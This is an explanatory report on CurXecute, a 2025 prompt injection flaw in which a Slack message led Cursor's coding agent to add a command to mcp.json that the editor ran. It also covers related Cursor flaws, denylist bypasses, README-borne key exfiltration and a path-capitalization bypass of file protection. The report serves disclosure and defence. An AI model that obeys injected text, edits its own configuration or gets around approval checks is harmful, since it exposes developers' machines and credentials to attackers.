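# CurXecute: the 2025 prompt injection flaw that let outside text run commands through the Cursor editor

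## What is Cursor, and why does its agent read text written by strangers?

CurXecute was a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, that let text from an outside source run commands on a programmer's computer. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed it on 1 August 2025. In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, Abu (2025) showed that a message on the workplace chat service Slack could lead Cursor's AI to change a settings file, and that Cursor then ran the command in that file before the user had agreed to anything. An outsider's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's computer is called remote code execution. Abu's command was a harmless test that created an empty file, and no attack on a real victim is publicly known. On 5 August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the flaw's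 entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-54135; MITRE, 2025, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files*).

### The editor and its agent

The startup Anysphere released the first version of Cursor in March 2023, according to *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, a guide to the flaw from the security company Tenable. Anysphere built Cursor from a fork of Visual Studio Code, meaning it copied the source code of Microsoft's popular editor and developed the copy separately. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Anysphere added AI that could edit several files at once and use the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands.

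CurXecute involves Cursor's agent, a language model that can read and write files, run commands and call outside services through Cursor. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request to do something, such as open a file, replace lines or run a command. Cursor carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next request, and this repeats until the task is finished. A programmer can therefore ask the agent in ordinary words to fix a bug, and it can search the project, change the code and run the tests.

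Cursor runs under the developer's own account, with what Abu calls "developer-level privileges", so a command that it starts can open any file that the developer could open. Those files include the source code of the employer's products. They usually also include the keys for logging in to servers and code repositories, and the credentials that the command-line tools of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google store in the home folder. An intruder with those credentials may get from the laptop into the company's own systems. Abu lists ransomware and data theft among the possible results, though the demonstration involved neither.

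Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Assistant Draws a Million Users Without Even Trying* (2025) reported that Cursor had about a million users in April 2025, and Contrary Research reported more than a million daily users by December. Anysphere said its users included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and Tenable repeats that claim on the company's word. Only people who had connected Cursor to a service like Slack were open to the attack in the form that Abu showed, and these figures don't measure how many there were.

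Cursor has since changed both owner and name. On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had completed its purchase of the company, which grew out of a partnership in April. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* that the price was $60 billion. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build and had kept its agent harness, the software around the model that carries out its requests. This report uses the older name because the CVE record and the 2025 research do.

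### How Slack messages reach the model

By default, an agent in an editor has only the user's requests and the files in the workspace, the project folder open in the editor. Much of the information a programmer needs is elsewhere, in bug reports, design documents and conversations with colleagues. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to such outside tools and data. The agent connects to each service through an MCP server, a program that, despite its name, often runs on the user's own computer.

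Slack makes a convenient example, since it is also the service in Abu's demonstration. To connect it, the user adds an entry to mcp.json, the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers and the command that starts each of them. The entry looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "slack": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-slack"],
      "env": { "SLACK_BOT_TOKEN": "the user's secret token" }
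    }
  }
}
```

The first field in the entry, "command", holds the name of the program to start. Here it is npx, a standard tool that downloads a JavaScript package from a public registry and runs it. The "args" field gives npx the name of the package, and "-y" skips the prompt asking whether to install it. The "env" field passes the secret token that the server uses to log in to Slack. Cursor's 2025 documentation page *What is MCP?* tells users to supply keys and tokens this way, so mcp.json may contain secrets as well as a list of programs to start.

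The "command" field can name programs other than npx. Cursor's current documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, also includes examples with Python and Docker, and the only condition is that the computer can find the program. Anyone who can write to mcp.json can therefore choose a program for Cursor to start. This is convenient for a user who wants to add a server, but it became dangerous because the agent could also write to the file.

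Once the Slack server is running, it gives Cursor a list of tools, which are functions the model can request by name. MCP-Universe's *Slack MCP Server* describes one tool that lists channels, by default 100 at a time, and another that fetches recent messages from a given channel. If the user asks for a summary of the day's messages, the model requests the second tool. By default, Cursor asks for the user's approval before running the tool, and the user can click to see the details of the request. The server then uses its token to fetch the messages from Slack and returns them to Cursor, which adds them to the text the model reads next.

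The user approves the request before the messages arrive, and so agrees to let the agent read a channel without knowing what is in it. They are unlikely to refuse, since they have just asked for the summary. Users who found the approval requests tiresome could also switch on auto-run, which lets the agent use MCP tools without approval.

A "public" channel in Slack is public within one organisation, not on the internet. The stranger in the Slack example may be a contractor, an employee with a grudge, someone who has stolen a colleague's password, or a customer whose complaint an automatic feed copies into the channel. The user also has to add the Slack app to each channel it needs to access, according to Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-slack*, the page for the package in the entry above. Other services are much easier for an attacker to use. Abu mentions issue trackers,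 customer support inboxes and search engines, and in many of these anyone can leave text for an agent to find.

It is hard to judge how common such connections were. Model Context Protocol lists 14,974 weekly downloads for the Slack package, but that number covers users of every program that supports MCP, and one user may account for many downloads. Slack has since built its own server, which it says can retrieve a channel's complete message history.

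Cursor looks for mcp.json in two places. The servers listed in ~/.cursor/mcp.json, where the tilde stands for the user's home folder, are available in every project. Those listed in a project's own .cursor/mcp.json are available only in that project. Files and folders whose names begin with a dot, called "dotfiles", hold settings by convention, and most file browsers hide them. The distinction between the two locations matters because the two main accounts of CurXecute disagree on it. Abu describes an attack on the file in the home folder, whereas the CVE record concerns the one in the workspace.

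### Why a model follows instructions from a stranger

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets their own instructions into that text. CurXecute involves indirect prompt injection, which requires no access to the model or to the user's keyboard. The attacker leaves instructions in material that the model will later read for its user, such as an email, a web page or a chat message, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

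A human assistant who found a stranger's order in a stack of letters would normally recognise it as part of the letters, but a language model cannot reliably do the same. It receives Anysphere's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the messages from Slack as one long sequence of text, and its next action depends on the whole sequence, including any text written by strangers. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than those of a document. This training only creates a tendency, which an attacker can overcome with a cleverly worded message.

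Databases once had a comparable weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms that expected a name or an address, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Telling a model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads would not be enough either, because users often want it to follow some of those instructions. A programmer who asks an agent to fix the problem in a bug report is asking it to act on someone else's text, which may include steps the agent should follow.

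Abu concludes that the pattern is "intrinsic" to agents, since the model's output decides what the program does next. Aim had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the same post advertises its products for monitoring agents while they run. But the claim also has support from outside Aim. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025), an independent programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen different products.

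### From EchoLeak to Cursor

Willison was commenting on EchoLeak, an earlier discovery by Aim that led the company to Cursor. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Before Copilot answers, it searches the user's material and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Those passages can come from an outsider's email. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, explains that a single crafted email was enough to extract data, and that the sender needed no account or password in the victim's organisation.

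According to Willison, attacks of this type require three things: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send the data out. The data typically leaves through a link. The injected instructions cause the model to put private information in the web address of a link in its answer, and when the user clicks the link, that information goes to the attacker's server. EchoLeak worked without a click, so it was called "zero-click", and Aim's researchers believed it was the first AI vulnerability of that kind.

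Microsoft had protected Copilot with a classifier (a separate model trained to recognise prompt injection) and a filter that removed suspicious links. According to Reddy and Gujral, an attack using one email got past both. This is better evidence for Abu's view than any argument about how models read, because a large company had built these defences against this very threat.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, and reports that there was no evidence of malicious use.

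Less than three months after the EchoLeak report, Cato Networks (2025), a network security company, announced on 3 September that it had bought Aim. It was Cato's first acquisition, and Aim's research now appears under Cato's name. Cato's website dates Abu's post, the original account of CurXecute, to 8 January 2025, half a year before Aim told Anysphere about the flaw. Most likely, the post is from 1 August, and someone read 1/8/2025 with the month first, as Americans do.

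Abu presents the step from Copilot to Cursor as obvious. If an email could take control of an office assistant, outside text could do the same to any agent that read it, and the damage would depend on what that agent could do. Copilot could leak only the data the model had in view, but Cursor's agent could change files and start programs on a developer's own computer. An attacker who can run a command there doesn't need to smuggle data out through a link in the model's answer, because the command can open a network connection itself. Cursor also already supported MCP, which gave its users a ready way to bring outside text to the agent.

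## How did a Slack message become a command on the developer's computer?

In Abu's demonstration, the user first added the Slack server through Cursor's interface, as many developers had already done. An attacker then posted a message in a public Slack channel. Later, the user opened a new chat with the agent and typed "Use Slack tools to summarize my messages."

To answer, the agent asked the Slack server for recent messages, and the attacker's post came back with the rest. The post persuaded the agent to "improve" mcp.json, Cursor's list of MCP servers, and the agent proposed this new entry:

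```json
"slack_summary": {
  "command": "touch",
  "args": ["~/mcp_rce"]
}
```

The entry has the same basic form as the genuine one for Slack, but instead of a server it names touch, a standard macOS and Linux command that creates an empty file. Cursor could not have detected this from the entry, because the only way to find out whether a program behaves like an MCP server is to start it and see whether it responds like one. Cursor started touch as soon as the entry was in the configuration file. The command created a file called mcp_rce in the user's home folder, as the attacker wanted, and then exited.

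Abu then listed the home folder and found the new file. The file showed that text from Slack had determined which program ran, and that the program had the user's permission to write to the home folder. French wrote in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* that the new entry would execute a file hosted on the MCP server. Abu's entry didn't need a hosted file because touch comes with the operating system.

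One success proves the flaw existed, but it doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. Abu doesn't name the model Cursor was using or say how many attempts the demonstration took.

### What the user agreed to

The attack worked only if the user connected Slack and later asked the agent to read a channel that contained the attacker's post. With Cursor's default settings, the user also had to approve the agent's request to use the Slack tool. The attacker could not force any of these steps, and the attack failed if nobody asked the agent to read the channel before the post became too old for the tool to fetch.

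The user did not have to open the attacker's message, click a link or accept a change to a file. Cursor's description in the CVE record refers to an attack "without user approval", meaning that the user never agreed to the new settings or the command, even if they had agreed to let the agent read a channel. A user could have read every request that Cursor displayed, approved only the harmless ones, and still ended up with mcp_rce in the home folder.

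The editor showed the proposed change to mcp.json with the usual option to reject it. But Aim told The Hacker News (2025), "Even if the edit is rejected, the code execution had already happened."

### Three conditions that had to hold together

The attack worked because the model followed the instructions in the message, Cursor saved the proposed edit to disk before the user could reject it, and Cursor then ran the new entry without confirmation.

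If the model had treated the attacker's post as one more message to summarise, it would have proposed no edit and the attack would have failed, even if the user paid no attention. But developers can't yet build a model that reliably ignores such messages, and an attacker whose first message fails can easily reword it and post again. Cursor's security documentation from October 2025 similarly describes limits on what the agent can do as the "primary protection", while the company continues to work on prompt injection itself.

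Cursor's agent also saved edits to files other than mcp.json before the user accepted them. On Cursor's user forum, Steve, in *Agent mode is saving file changes before I can have reviewed / Accepted*, complained that a web page under development reloaded with the agent's changes before anyone had clicked "accept". Another user replied that the agent always wrote to disk immediately, and that the reject button reversed the change afterwards. Saving early is useful because compilers and test programs read files from disk, so the agent must save its changes before it can test them. For most source code, reversing a bad change is good enough. With mcp.json, Cursor could restore the old text but could not undo a command that had already run.

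If Cursor had waited for the user to accept the edit before saving it, the attack would have failed against anyone who read the change and rejected it. It could still have succeeded against someone who accepted all of the agent's changes at once without looking. Cursor has continued to save changes to ordinary files immediately, but changes to configuration files need approval first, according to documentation it was still publishing in September 2026. Cursor also warns there that with automatic reloading, the agent's changes may run before the user has reviewed them, as Steve had noticed.

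Aim told The Hacker News that the last condition, the automatic starting of new entries in the home folder's mcp.json, was the "core cause". Without it, the attacker's entry would have done nothing until the user enabled it. Requiring that step would have been the most direct way to stop the attack, because it would have worked however the entry got into the file.

A later version of Cursor shows what the missing question might have looked like. *Enable MCP Notifiat*, a forum post by James_Swirhun from early 2026, describes a notice in version 2.3.41 that appeared after a change to a project's mcp.json. In it, Cursor named the new MCP server it had detected and asked whether to enable it. A notice like this would have stopped Abu's attack only if the user had said no, and the attacker chooses the server's name. Someone who had just asked for a summary of their Slack messages might well have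 agreed to enable "slack_summary". The notice would have been more useful if it had also shown the command.

By version 2.4.22, Cursor had dropped the notice and left new project servers disabled, so a hurried user had nothing to click. Cursor's support staff told Swirhun that the change was meant to reduce pop-ups and was not permanent.

### Which copy of mcp.json did the agent change?

Abu and Cursor describe different attacks under the same CVE number. In Abu's account, the agent rewrites the copy in the home folder, and Tenable understood Aim's example the same way. In the CVE record, Cursor describes an attack involving the copy in the workspace.

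According to Cursor, the agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile, but not to create a new one or to write other files in the workspace. The attack therefore worked only in a project with no mcp.json. The agent could create the file with the attacker's command in it, and Cursor would run the command.

The same gap affected other settings files. *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a separate Cursor flaw in almost the same words, except that the missing file is .vscode/settings.json, which holds a project's editor settings. Cursor had evidently recognised that an agent shouldn't change such files freely, but protected only existing ones.

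That gap can't explain Abu's attack. Cursor's rule covers files in the workspace, and the home folder is normally outside it. The file in the home folder probably existed already, since the user had added Slack before the attack began and Cursor had to record that server somewhere. Abu calls the change a rewrite, which is consistent with the file already existing. If the Slack entry was in the project's own mcp.json instead, that file existed too, and by Cursor's account the agent would have needed approval to edit it.

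Both accounts can still be true. A developer who keeps the Slack entry in the home folder may well be working on a project with no mcp.json of its own. The same Slack message could then lead the agent either to edit the file in the home folder or to create one in the project. Either way, Cursor starts a program because its name has appeared in a trusted file. Most likely, there were two ways to write to such a file, and Abu demonstrated one while Cursor described the other. The advisory, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, also warns that the agent could write sensitive MCP files "on the host", meaning anywhere on the user's computer, which covers both.

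It is unclear what protection the file in the home folder had. Two months after the disclosure, *Cursor IDE Security Best Practices & Tips* (Naamnih and Kishaless, 2025) described a Cursor setting meant to keep the agent away from files outside the workspace as "critically flawed and easily bypassed". If Cursor had the same setting in July, that weakness could explain how Abu's edit got through, but neither Abu nor Cursor mentions it.

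A new project file may also have needed a click before it ran. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, studied another Cursor flaw in the same month that Aim reported this one. They found that Cursor asked for approval the first time it found a server listed in a project folder. If it also asked when the agent had just created the file, the attack needed one more click than the phrase "without user approval" in CurXecute's CVE record implies. But they tested files that arrived with a shared project, and Cursor may have treated a file written by its own agent differently.

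Their finding is easier to reconcile with Abu's version. A project folder often comes from other people, so it makes sense for Cursor to ask the user before starting a program listed there. Only the user is supposed to edit the file in the home folder, so Cursor may have trusted its contents. That trust would have been misplaced once the agent could write to the file on a stranger's instructions.

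Abu's account is the better evidence for how the demonstration worked because it includes a command and a visible result. Cursor could inspect its own code, so its account is more reliable on the gap in its approval rule. Later descriptions do little to settle the difference between the two accounts. *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, repeats Cursor's text, and SecurityWeek gives both versions without choosing between them.

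Abu's statement that Cursor ran "any new entry" may also be too broad. In the forum post *SSE MCP registered via `mcp.json` is disabled by default*, MaxKless reported that a server an editor extension added to mcp.json started out disabled. The report doesn't contradict Abu's result, because Cursor connects to that kind of server instead of starting it with a command.

### Did automatic running have to be switched on?

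In its alert *Cursor Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-54135)*, the security company NSFOCUS says the command ran immediately if Cursor's "Auto-Run" setting was enabled. Neither Abu's post nor the CVE record mentions this condition. NSFOCUS advised users who couldn't update to turn the setting off. It refers to Cursor's advisory and doesn't describe any test of its own.

The condition may come from confusing two similar terms. Abu uses "auto-start" to mean that Cursor starts a new server by itself. The Hacker News calls this an "auto-run mode", but Auto-Run is also the name of a setting that lets the agent run terminal commands and use MCP tools without asking. Starting a server from mcp.json is a different action from either of these.

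Even Cursor's staff have been unsure what the Auto-Run setting covers. In *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported in 2026 that the agent still changed files without asking when Auto-Run was set to "Ask Every Time". A support employee replied that the setting applied only to terminal commands and MCP tools, then conceded that its description also mentioned file writes. That exchange concerned version 3.1, released long after CurXecute. But the setting may also have affected which files the agent could change at the time of CurXecute, because the list by Naamnih and Kishaless shows that Cursor stores its dotfile protection under a name that begins with "yolo", its old term for Auto-Run.

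The attack would probably have worked without Auto-Run. Abu doesn't give the setting used in the demonstration, so this is an inference from how Cursor describes Auto-Run. With Auto-Run off, Cursor would have asked before using the Slack tool, but a user who wanted a summary would have said yes.

### Other ways to deliver the message

Aim demonstrated the attack only through Slack. Abu's claim that other services could carry the message is plausible, because nothing after the agent reads the message depends on Slack. Cursor handles a proposed change to mcp.json the same way wherever the instruction came from. The services differ mainly in how easily an attacker can get text into them and how likely the agent is to read it.

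Strangers can often file bug reports in a public issue tracker, and a developer may then ask the agent to read a report and fix the bug. This could suit an attacker better than a Slack summary, because the user already expects the agent to change files. Support inboxes also receive messages from outsiders. French mentions a June 2025 demonstration in which Cato Networks, Aim's later owner, put instructions in support tickets in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. AI tools connected to Atlassian, Jira's maker, could then leak sensitive information. Cato's attack did not run a command through Cursor, but it showed that a ticket can carry an attacker's instructions.

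Targeting a particular developer through search results is harder, because the attacker has to publish a page that comes up when the developer's agent runs a search.

An attacker may not need an MCP server to deliver the text. The Hacker News also reported that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in the README file of a GitHub project. When a user asked Cursor to download the project and help set it up, the agent read the file, searched the workspace for secret keys and sent them to the attacker. This attack did not involve mcp.json, but the agent again followed a stranger's instructions while doing an ordinary task for its user.

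## How was the flaw reported, fixed and rated?

Aim reported CurXecute to Cursor privately and waited to publish its post until an update was available, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. The public CVE record appeared about four weeks after the first report.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Aim reports the flaw to Cursor's security team | Abu |
| 8 July | Cursor merges a patch into its main branch | Abu |
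| 16 July | GitHub reserves the number CVE-2025-54135 | MITRE |
| 29 July | Cursor releases version 1.3 | Charikov and colleagues |
| 1 August | Aim publishes its post | Abu |
| 5 August | GitHub publishes the CVE record | MITRE |

GitHub, the code-hosting company, is in this list because it issues CVE numbers on Cursor's behalf. NVD gives 4 August as the publication date because the record went out just after midnight UTC, when it was still the evening of 3 August in the United States. Aim's post had already included the CVE number, but companies that check their software against the CVE list had no entry to match until about three days after the attack became public.

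### When the fix reached users

On 8 July, the day after Aim reported the flaw, Cursor's developers added the patch to the main branch, the shared copy of the source code from which they build new versions. Users got the patch only when they installed a version built from that copy, and Cursor had scheduled it for version 1.3. Most users therefore waited another three weeks, and then had three days to update before Aim published the details. CyberScoop's *Cursor’s AI coding agent morphed ‘into local shell’ with one-line prompt attack* misread Aim's timeline and reported that the patch was in an update on 8 July.

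Some people received 1.3 earlier. In a forum thread for testers, Cursor offered it first to users who had signed up for early access, and staff admitted that it had also gone to some others by mistake. A bug report by positron in *Executes commands without permission* lists version 1.3.0, in a build dated 23 July. If that was the first build to go out, even the earliest testers waited more than two weeks.

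Several testers disliked the new version, and Cursor's staff told them they could go back to 1.2, which still had the flaw. Staff gave similar advice to positron, who had complained that the update seemed to have switched on Auto-Run. They didn't mention the security risk in either reply. Aim had not yet published when the testing began, and the staff who answered may not have known about the flaw.

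### Which versions were safe?

According to Abu, version 1.3 fixed the flaw and all earlier versions were vulnerable. The CVE record instead gives 1.3.9 as the first fixed version. NSFOCUS and AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also give 1.3.9 as the fixed version, but list only 1.2.1 and earlier as affected. They don't account for the versions in between, including 1.2.4 and the first builds of 1.3. Tenable gives the same two version numbers but misprints 1.2.1 as "1.21".

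Both NSFOCUS and AhnLab cite Cursor's advisory, so 1.2.1 probably comes from there. It may be the version that was current when Aim reported the flaw. That would fit with MCPoison, a Cursor flaw that the security company Check Point reported nine days later, for which Tenable gives 1.2.4 as the last affected version. There is no sign that Cursor fixed CurXecute between 1.2.1 and 1.2.4, and Cursor's *Changelog* describes 1.2.2 and 1.2.4 as small improvements to the interface and performance.

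The difference between 1.3 and 1.3.9 matters more, because someone who followed Aim's advice on 1 August could have installed 1.3 and stopped there. The changelog lists nine patches to version 1.3, and the entry for the last is just "Security fixes". A user in Cursor's forum thread posted details of build 1.3.6, dated 30 July, the day after the general release. Version 1.3.9 therefore seems to have come out between 30 July and 5 August, when it appeared in the CVE record, so it may not have existed when Aim published its post.

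The patch of 8 July may have stopped Abu's attack on the file in the home folder and gone out in 1.3, while 1.3.9 closed the gap for new dotfiles that the CVE record describes. That would also fit the two different descriptions of the attack. CVE-2025-54130, the flaw in editor settings files, depended on the same gap, and Cursor fixed it in 1.3.9. But Cursor may have finished the whole repair in 1.3 and named its newest version in the record to be safe.

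A user could safely conclude that versions 1.2.4 and earlier were vulnerable and that 1.3.9 had the published fix. Anyone on a version in between had good reason to update again. Cursor installs updates automatically by default, as Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) explains, so most users would have moved past these versions without choosing to. The risk lasted longer for companies that freeze their software at one version, for example so that an update can't disrupt many laptops at once. Backslash Security also found that Cursor keeps no public archive of old builds, so outsiders can't now run the attack on 1.3 and 1.3.9 to settle which version first fixed the flaw.

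The release notes gave users little reason to update quickly. Cursor announced version 1.3 on its forum as an update with "many quality of life improvements" and did not mention security. The fuller changelog refers to security only briefly, in the entry for 1.3.9 and in a line about removing a list of forbidden commands. It does not mention CurXecute or MCPoison.

### What the fix changed

Cursor does not publish its editor's source code, and neither Cursor nor Aim has described the patch in detail. In the CVE record, Cursor identifies the missing approval for new dotfiles as the problem and gives the version that fixed it. After the fix, the agent presumably needed approval to create a dotfile, as it already did to edit one. Cursor does not mention in the record that the editor started new servers automatically, which Aim considered the core cause.

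Check Point's work on MCPoison, a different attack on servers in a shared project, offers some outside evidence. After the release of 1.3, Charikov and colleagues found that any change to an MCP configuration, even an added space, brought up a request for approval and took effect only if the user agreed. A check at that point would have stopped Abu's attack, however the attacker's text had reached the file, if it covered new entries and the file in the home folder. Check Point does not report on either case, and Abu doesn't report repeating the Slack demonstration on a fixed version.

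Outside researchers are therefore known to have confirmed only one part of the fix, the approval request for changed project entries. Users had to rely on statements from Cursor and Aim for the rest.

### The other flaws Cursor closed

MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136) also made Cursor run an attacker's command from mcp.json, but it exploited an approval the user had already given. Once a user had approved a server, Cursor recognised it only by name. In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker added a server with a harmless command to a shared project, waited for a teammate to approve it, then replaced the command and kept the name. Cursor then ran the new command without asking every time the teammate opened the project. Charikov and colleagues used this to gain lasting remote access to the teammate's machine.

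The attacker in MCPoison must be able to write to the configuration file. According to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), this requires permission to change the version of the project the victim is working on, or some other way of writing files on the victim's computer. In CurXecute the attacker only needs to get the agent to read some text, and the agent then writes the file. The user in MCPoison had at least approved a server with that name, whereas the user in Aim's demonstration had only agreed to let the agent read Slack. MCPoison didn't need a language model, since any editor that remembered approvals by name alone would have had the same weakness.

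CVE-2025-54130, the flaw in editor settings files, was much closer to CurXecute. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that GitHub reserved this CVE number in the same second as CurXecute's. GitHub reserved MCPoison's number in that second too. It probably reserved a batch of numbers at once, so 16 July may not be the day Cursor asked for one.

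Two security companies had meanwhile reported weaknesses in Auto-Run. Users who switched it on could keep a denylist of commands that Cursor was not to run without asking. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025), published on 21 July, described four ways for an agent to run a forbidden command anyway. One of them worked for every command, so a longer list would not solve the problem. Cursor at first replied that users should choose their entries more carefully, then told Backslash Security that it would drop the denylist in version 1.3.

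HiddenLayer, which had independently reported the denylist weakness, published its findings ten days later in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor* (Schulz, Yeung and Bonner, 2025). In its demonstration, the agent used a program that the user had put on the denylist to send a secret key to an attacker.

These reports also point to a limit of the CurXecute fix. An agent that can run any terminal command can use one to change mcp.json and avoid Cursor's check on file edits, though it has little need to, since it can run the attacker's command directly. Backslash Security made the same point, calling Cursor's dotfile protection worthless against such an agent. The problem affected only people who had turned on Auto-Run, because by default Cursor asked before every terminal command.

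With the denylist gone, users of Auto-Run could keep an allowlist of commands that needed no approval, and Cursor would ask about all others. This is a better design because Cursor asks about a command the user forgot to list instead of running it. But the allowlist also had weaknesses. GCVE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025) describes one that Cursor fixed in 1.3, and HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes another that HiddenLayer reported on the day 1.3 came out. Cursor told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary".

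### How the severity score was worked out

CurXecute has published CVSS scores of 8.5, 8.6 and 9.8. An assessor makes eight judgements about a flaw, and a formula converts them into a score. CurXecute has two sets of judgements, one published with Cursor's advisory and one by NVD.

| Judgement | Cursor | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
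| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | Low | None |
| Action needed from a user | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | High | High |
| Harm to availability | High | High |
| Resulting score | 8.5 | 9.8 |

"Scope" is "changed" if the attack can harm something outside the security authority that controls the flawed program, as when an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine into the computer that runs it. The last three judgements concern whether data stays secret, whether it stays correct, and whether the system keeps working.

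Each of Cursor's first four judgements has a numerical value, and multiplying these by a constant of 8.22 gives the exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is. "High" harm has the value 0.56, and the formula combines the three kinds of harm as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.9148. The calculation for a changed scope is then:

```text
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.777
Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048
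Score = 1.08 × (1.777 + 6.048) = 8.451
```

CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 8.5. But the CVE record shows 8.6 for the same judgements, and Abu, SecurityWeek and NSFOCUS repeat that figure. NVD's recalculation and Tenable give 8.5. The error has no practical effect because both scores fall in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). NVD rates the flaw "critical" based on its own judgements, which more than double the exploitability score, to 3.9, and slightly lower the impact score, to 5.9.

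Cursor's judgement of complexity fits the demonstrated attack better. The attack depended on things outside the attacker's control, including which services the user had connected and whether the model followed the message. "Low" complexity would mean the attacker could expect the attack to work repeatedly, and Aim published no success rate to support that.

Cursor's rating of "low" for the privileges required also fits the Slack example, because the attacker needed an account that could post in the channel. NVD's rating of "none" would be right for a bug tracker open to anyone, but Aim did not demonstrate the attack with one.

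NVD has the stronger case on scope. The editor and the command it started both ran under the developer's account, so the command gained no permissions on the computer that the editor lacked. Cursor's rating is also hard to reconcile with the 7.5 it gave CVE-2025-54130, where it marked the scope as unchanged but otherwise made the same choices. Both flaws let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer, and Cursor has not explained why only one changed the scope.

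Both assessments also seem wrong about user interaction. Aim's attack worked only after the user asked for a summary of Slack messages, and CVSS normally counts an ordinary action like that. Correcting this lowers Cursor's score to 8.0 and NVD's to 8.8. Setting the scope in Cursor's version to "unchanged" as well lowers its score to 7.1. A score between 7.1 and 8.0 therefore describes the Slack demonstration best. That is still high, because an attacker who succeeds can run any command the developer could.

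### Evidence of real attacks

A CVSS score measures how serious a flaw is, not whether anyone has exploited it. CISA assessed exploitation separately on 5 August and recorded none. It also judged the attack not "automatable", meaning that an attacker could not reliably run it against many targets without work on each. That is consistent with an attack that has to wait for a user's request. CISA rated the technical impact "total", its term for a flaw that gives an attacker full control of the affected software.

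CISA wrote its entry four days after Aim's post and had not updated it by October 2026, so the entry is weak evidence about what happened later. Even at the time, "none" was surprising, because CISA has a separate category for flaws with a public demonstration. CISA may have reasoned that Aim had published the test command but not the Slack message that led the agent to write it.

Tenable says no one exploited CurXecute as a zero-day (before a fix existed). The only reason it gives is that Aim had reported the flaw privately. Private reporting keeps the researchers' findings from spreading early, but it doesn't rule out that someone else had found the same flaw.

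The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It compares the vulnerability's features, such as its type and whether exploit code is public, with past records of attacks. On 20 October 2026, MITRE's record for CurXecute showed an EPSS estimate of 1.8%, higher than for about 78% of scored vulnerabilities. The estimate for CVE-2025-54130, a nearly identical flaw, was 0.25% in June. Aim's published demonstration and the press coverage may account for much of the difference.

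EPSS is also poorly suited to this kind of attack. Its records come largely from sensors that scan network traffic for known attack patterns, which works well for attacks on public web servers. A message that an agent on an employee's laptop reads from a company Slack channel would probably never reach such a sensor.

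## Did the fix hold, and do other coding agents share the weakness?

After CurXecute, Cursor's agent was supposed to need approval before it created or changed mcp.json. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the AI security company Lakera, found that the agent could skip the approval request by changing the capitalization of the file's path. GCVE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the public record of this flaw (CVE-2025-59944), lists every version up to 1.6.23 as vulnerable. It appeared on 3 October, two months after Aim's post. Developers who had installed 1.3.9 because of CurXecute had to update again, to 1.7.

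Cursor checked the path of each file the agent tried to write against a list of protected paths, but the check was case-sensitive. macOS and Windows ignore case in file paths by default. If the agent tried to write to .Cursor/mcp.json, Cursor didn't find that path on its list and allowed the edit, and the operating system then opened the protected file. Most Linux systems would have created a separate file instead. Lakera adds that a redundant step in the path, which the operating system ignores, had the same effect. In version 1.7, Cursor converts each path to a standard form and ignores case when comparing paths.

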